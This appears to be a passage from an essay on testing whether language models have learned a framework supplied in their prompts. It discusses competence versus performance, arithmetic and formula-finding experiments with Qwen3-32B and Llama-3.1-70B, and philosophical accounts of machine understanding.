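Barman and colleagues provide a clear case where prior knowledge makes it hard to tell whether a model used the framework in its prompt. They gave models a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write out every step as well as the sum. With five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but all the steps were also right in only 24 of those 90. Some of the other 66 may contain only a slip in copying out a step. Still, the model had learned to add before it saw this procedure, so the correct sum was also its default answer and is little evidence of whether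 it used the procedure.

Users often can't know whether their framework is new to a model, because developers keep much of their training data confidential. But users can search for earlier versions of the idea. Finding one matters a great deal to a user who wants to claim that the model learned the theory from them, though it may not matter to someone who only wants correct predictions.

### What a failure can mean

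Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in his 1965 work on grammar. People who know English well still lose track of a sentence with too many nested clauses, and we don't conclude that they lack the grammar.

Models also fail tests for reasons unrelated to the capacity the tests are meant to measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a model without instruction training that can't answer a question about someone's false belief in the required format but may still assign a higher probability to the right continuation than to the wrong one. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes a dispute in which some researchers took a drop in scores on harder problems as evidence that models can't reason by analogy in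 general. Others replied that those problems also required counting. The paper also points out that a model may have too little computation available when it answers. A request for a bare label, for example, leaves no room for written reasoning.

Such obstacles don't affect all models equally. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) compares small models with young children, who often fail a test because of an extra difficulty in the task. A complicated prompt may therefore exaggerate the difference in how well a small model and a large one have absorbed a framework.

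In another experiment, Barman and colleagues gave models school mathematics problems and asked for the general formula behind each one. For example, a farm that collects *a* eggs, uses *b* and *c* of them, and sells the rest at *d* dollars each earns (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 of 214 problems. When it applied those formulas to new problems with the same structure, it solved 181 of the 191 with ordinary numbers but only 90 with the most demanding numbers. Barman and colleagues rightly count this as a failure to apply an abstraction reliably. But the formula was correct in all 191 cases, and a person without a calculator would also do worse as the numbers got harder.

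The pattern of errors can help separate the two explanations. On the digit-by-digit procedure, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% with five-digit numbers to 39% with 35-digit numbers. With a constant error rate per digit, it would have fallen to 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so occasional slips could explain most of the decline. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 82% to 0%. The same calculation gives 25%, so something else must have gone wrong as well.

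For the riot rule, a tester can change the suspected obstacle and keep the rule the same:

| Possible reason for a wrong label | What to try |
|---|---|
| The report is hard to follow | Give the same facts as a short list |
| The prompt is too long | Include only the entries for riots and demonstrations |
| The rule is ambiguous | Have two people label the report from the codebook alone |
| The model refuses, or takes the definition for an error | Explain that the unusual definition is deliberate |

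If the model labels a case correctly when the prompt is shorter, it could apply the rule all along, though it may still be useless to someone who needs it to work with the whole codebook. A refusal also doesn't show that the model misunderstood the definitions it was given. It may even be the right response, as when GPT-4 declined to apply definitions that contradicted each other. Block similarly distinguishes a capacity from a disposition, since a system may be able to respond intelligently but not do so, for instance because it believes that this isn't in its interest.

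The distinction between competence and performance can also be used to excuse every failure. Someone who believes that a model has absorbed a framework can always suggest another obstacle that kept it from answering well. The suggestion is worth taking seriously only if it predicts that removing the obstacle will improve the answers. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that the distinction applies to successes too, since a high score may come from a shallow shortcut.

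### Does the model understand the framework?

Suppose a model labels 95 of 100 new reports correctly, handles the exception for repeated clashes, and changes its answers when the rule changes. Does it understand the riot rule?

On one view, success on new cases does show understanding, because understanding is an ability of this kind. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2016 that understanding why something is so means having control of the connection between the reason and the result. A child whose father says that the house burned down because of faulty wiring knows why it burned down, but doesn't yet understand why if the child can't explain how wiring starts a fire, apply the point to another house, or say what would have prevented it. A model that can only recite the riot rule is in much the same position.

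One objection is that even plain knowledge requires some abilities, so abilities can't distinguish understanding from knowledge. Kunihisa Morita replies that a person needs those abilities before learning a fact and gains no new ones by learning it, whereas to understand something is to gain a new ability. This distinction fits frameworks well, because a model could already quote any text in its prompt, but labelling riots the BFRS way is a new ability.

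The best argument for this view is that we already judge people by what they can do. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, mentions a five-year-old who uses language very well but can't diagram a sentence or say what makes one ungrammatical. Nobody would say the child doesn't know the language. "What counts is use!", as Lupyan puts it, and the same should go for models.

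Others think understanding depends on the right kind of internal mechanism. Block's machine is their best argument, since it has the ability but seems to understand nothing. This view rules out some mechanisms, but many others may be good enough, and models don't have to work as people do. Block imagines Martians who behave just like us but process information very differently, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

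Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, apply this approach to current research on models' internals. They argue that the findings make it increasingly hard to claim that models merely imitate linguistic patterns, but also that models differ from people in running many dissimilar mechanisms side by side. If researchers showed that a model's riot labels depended on an internal distinction between state forces and everyone else, they would have a reason to expect success on reports unlike any in the test, which a score alone can't give them. But most users can't look inside the models they use, and even researchers who can may find one good mechanism without knowing whether it, rather than another, will determine the model's answer in the next case.

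In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro accepts talk of "real understanding" only if it makes an independent difference to what we can observe or explain. Many people concede that a machine performs well but deny that this shows understanding, without saying what evidence would change their minds. A claim about mechanisms meets Gilestro's condition if it predicts where the model will go wrong.

Finally, some people would rather not say that models "understand". *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes critics who say that such language exaggerates what AI systems can do and distorts moral judgments about them. A 2023 editorial in Nature Reviews Physics recommended editing it out of publications. Their case is strongest where the word could lead readers to a false conclusion, such as that a model which explains a concept well will also use it correctly. Reporting only the result, for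 example that the model labelled 95 of 100 reports correctly, avoids this risk.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that people who gave up the word would soon need to reinvent it. They describe a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling case and needs to know whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments fit together or is only repeating medical language. They argue that vocabulary without any mental terms can't draw such distinctions finely enough. A political scientist with a hundred labelled reports can probably manage without the word, because the score and a list of the errors contain all the test's results. The doctor, however, has only one patient and no answer key, and must still decide whether to trust the model's answer.
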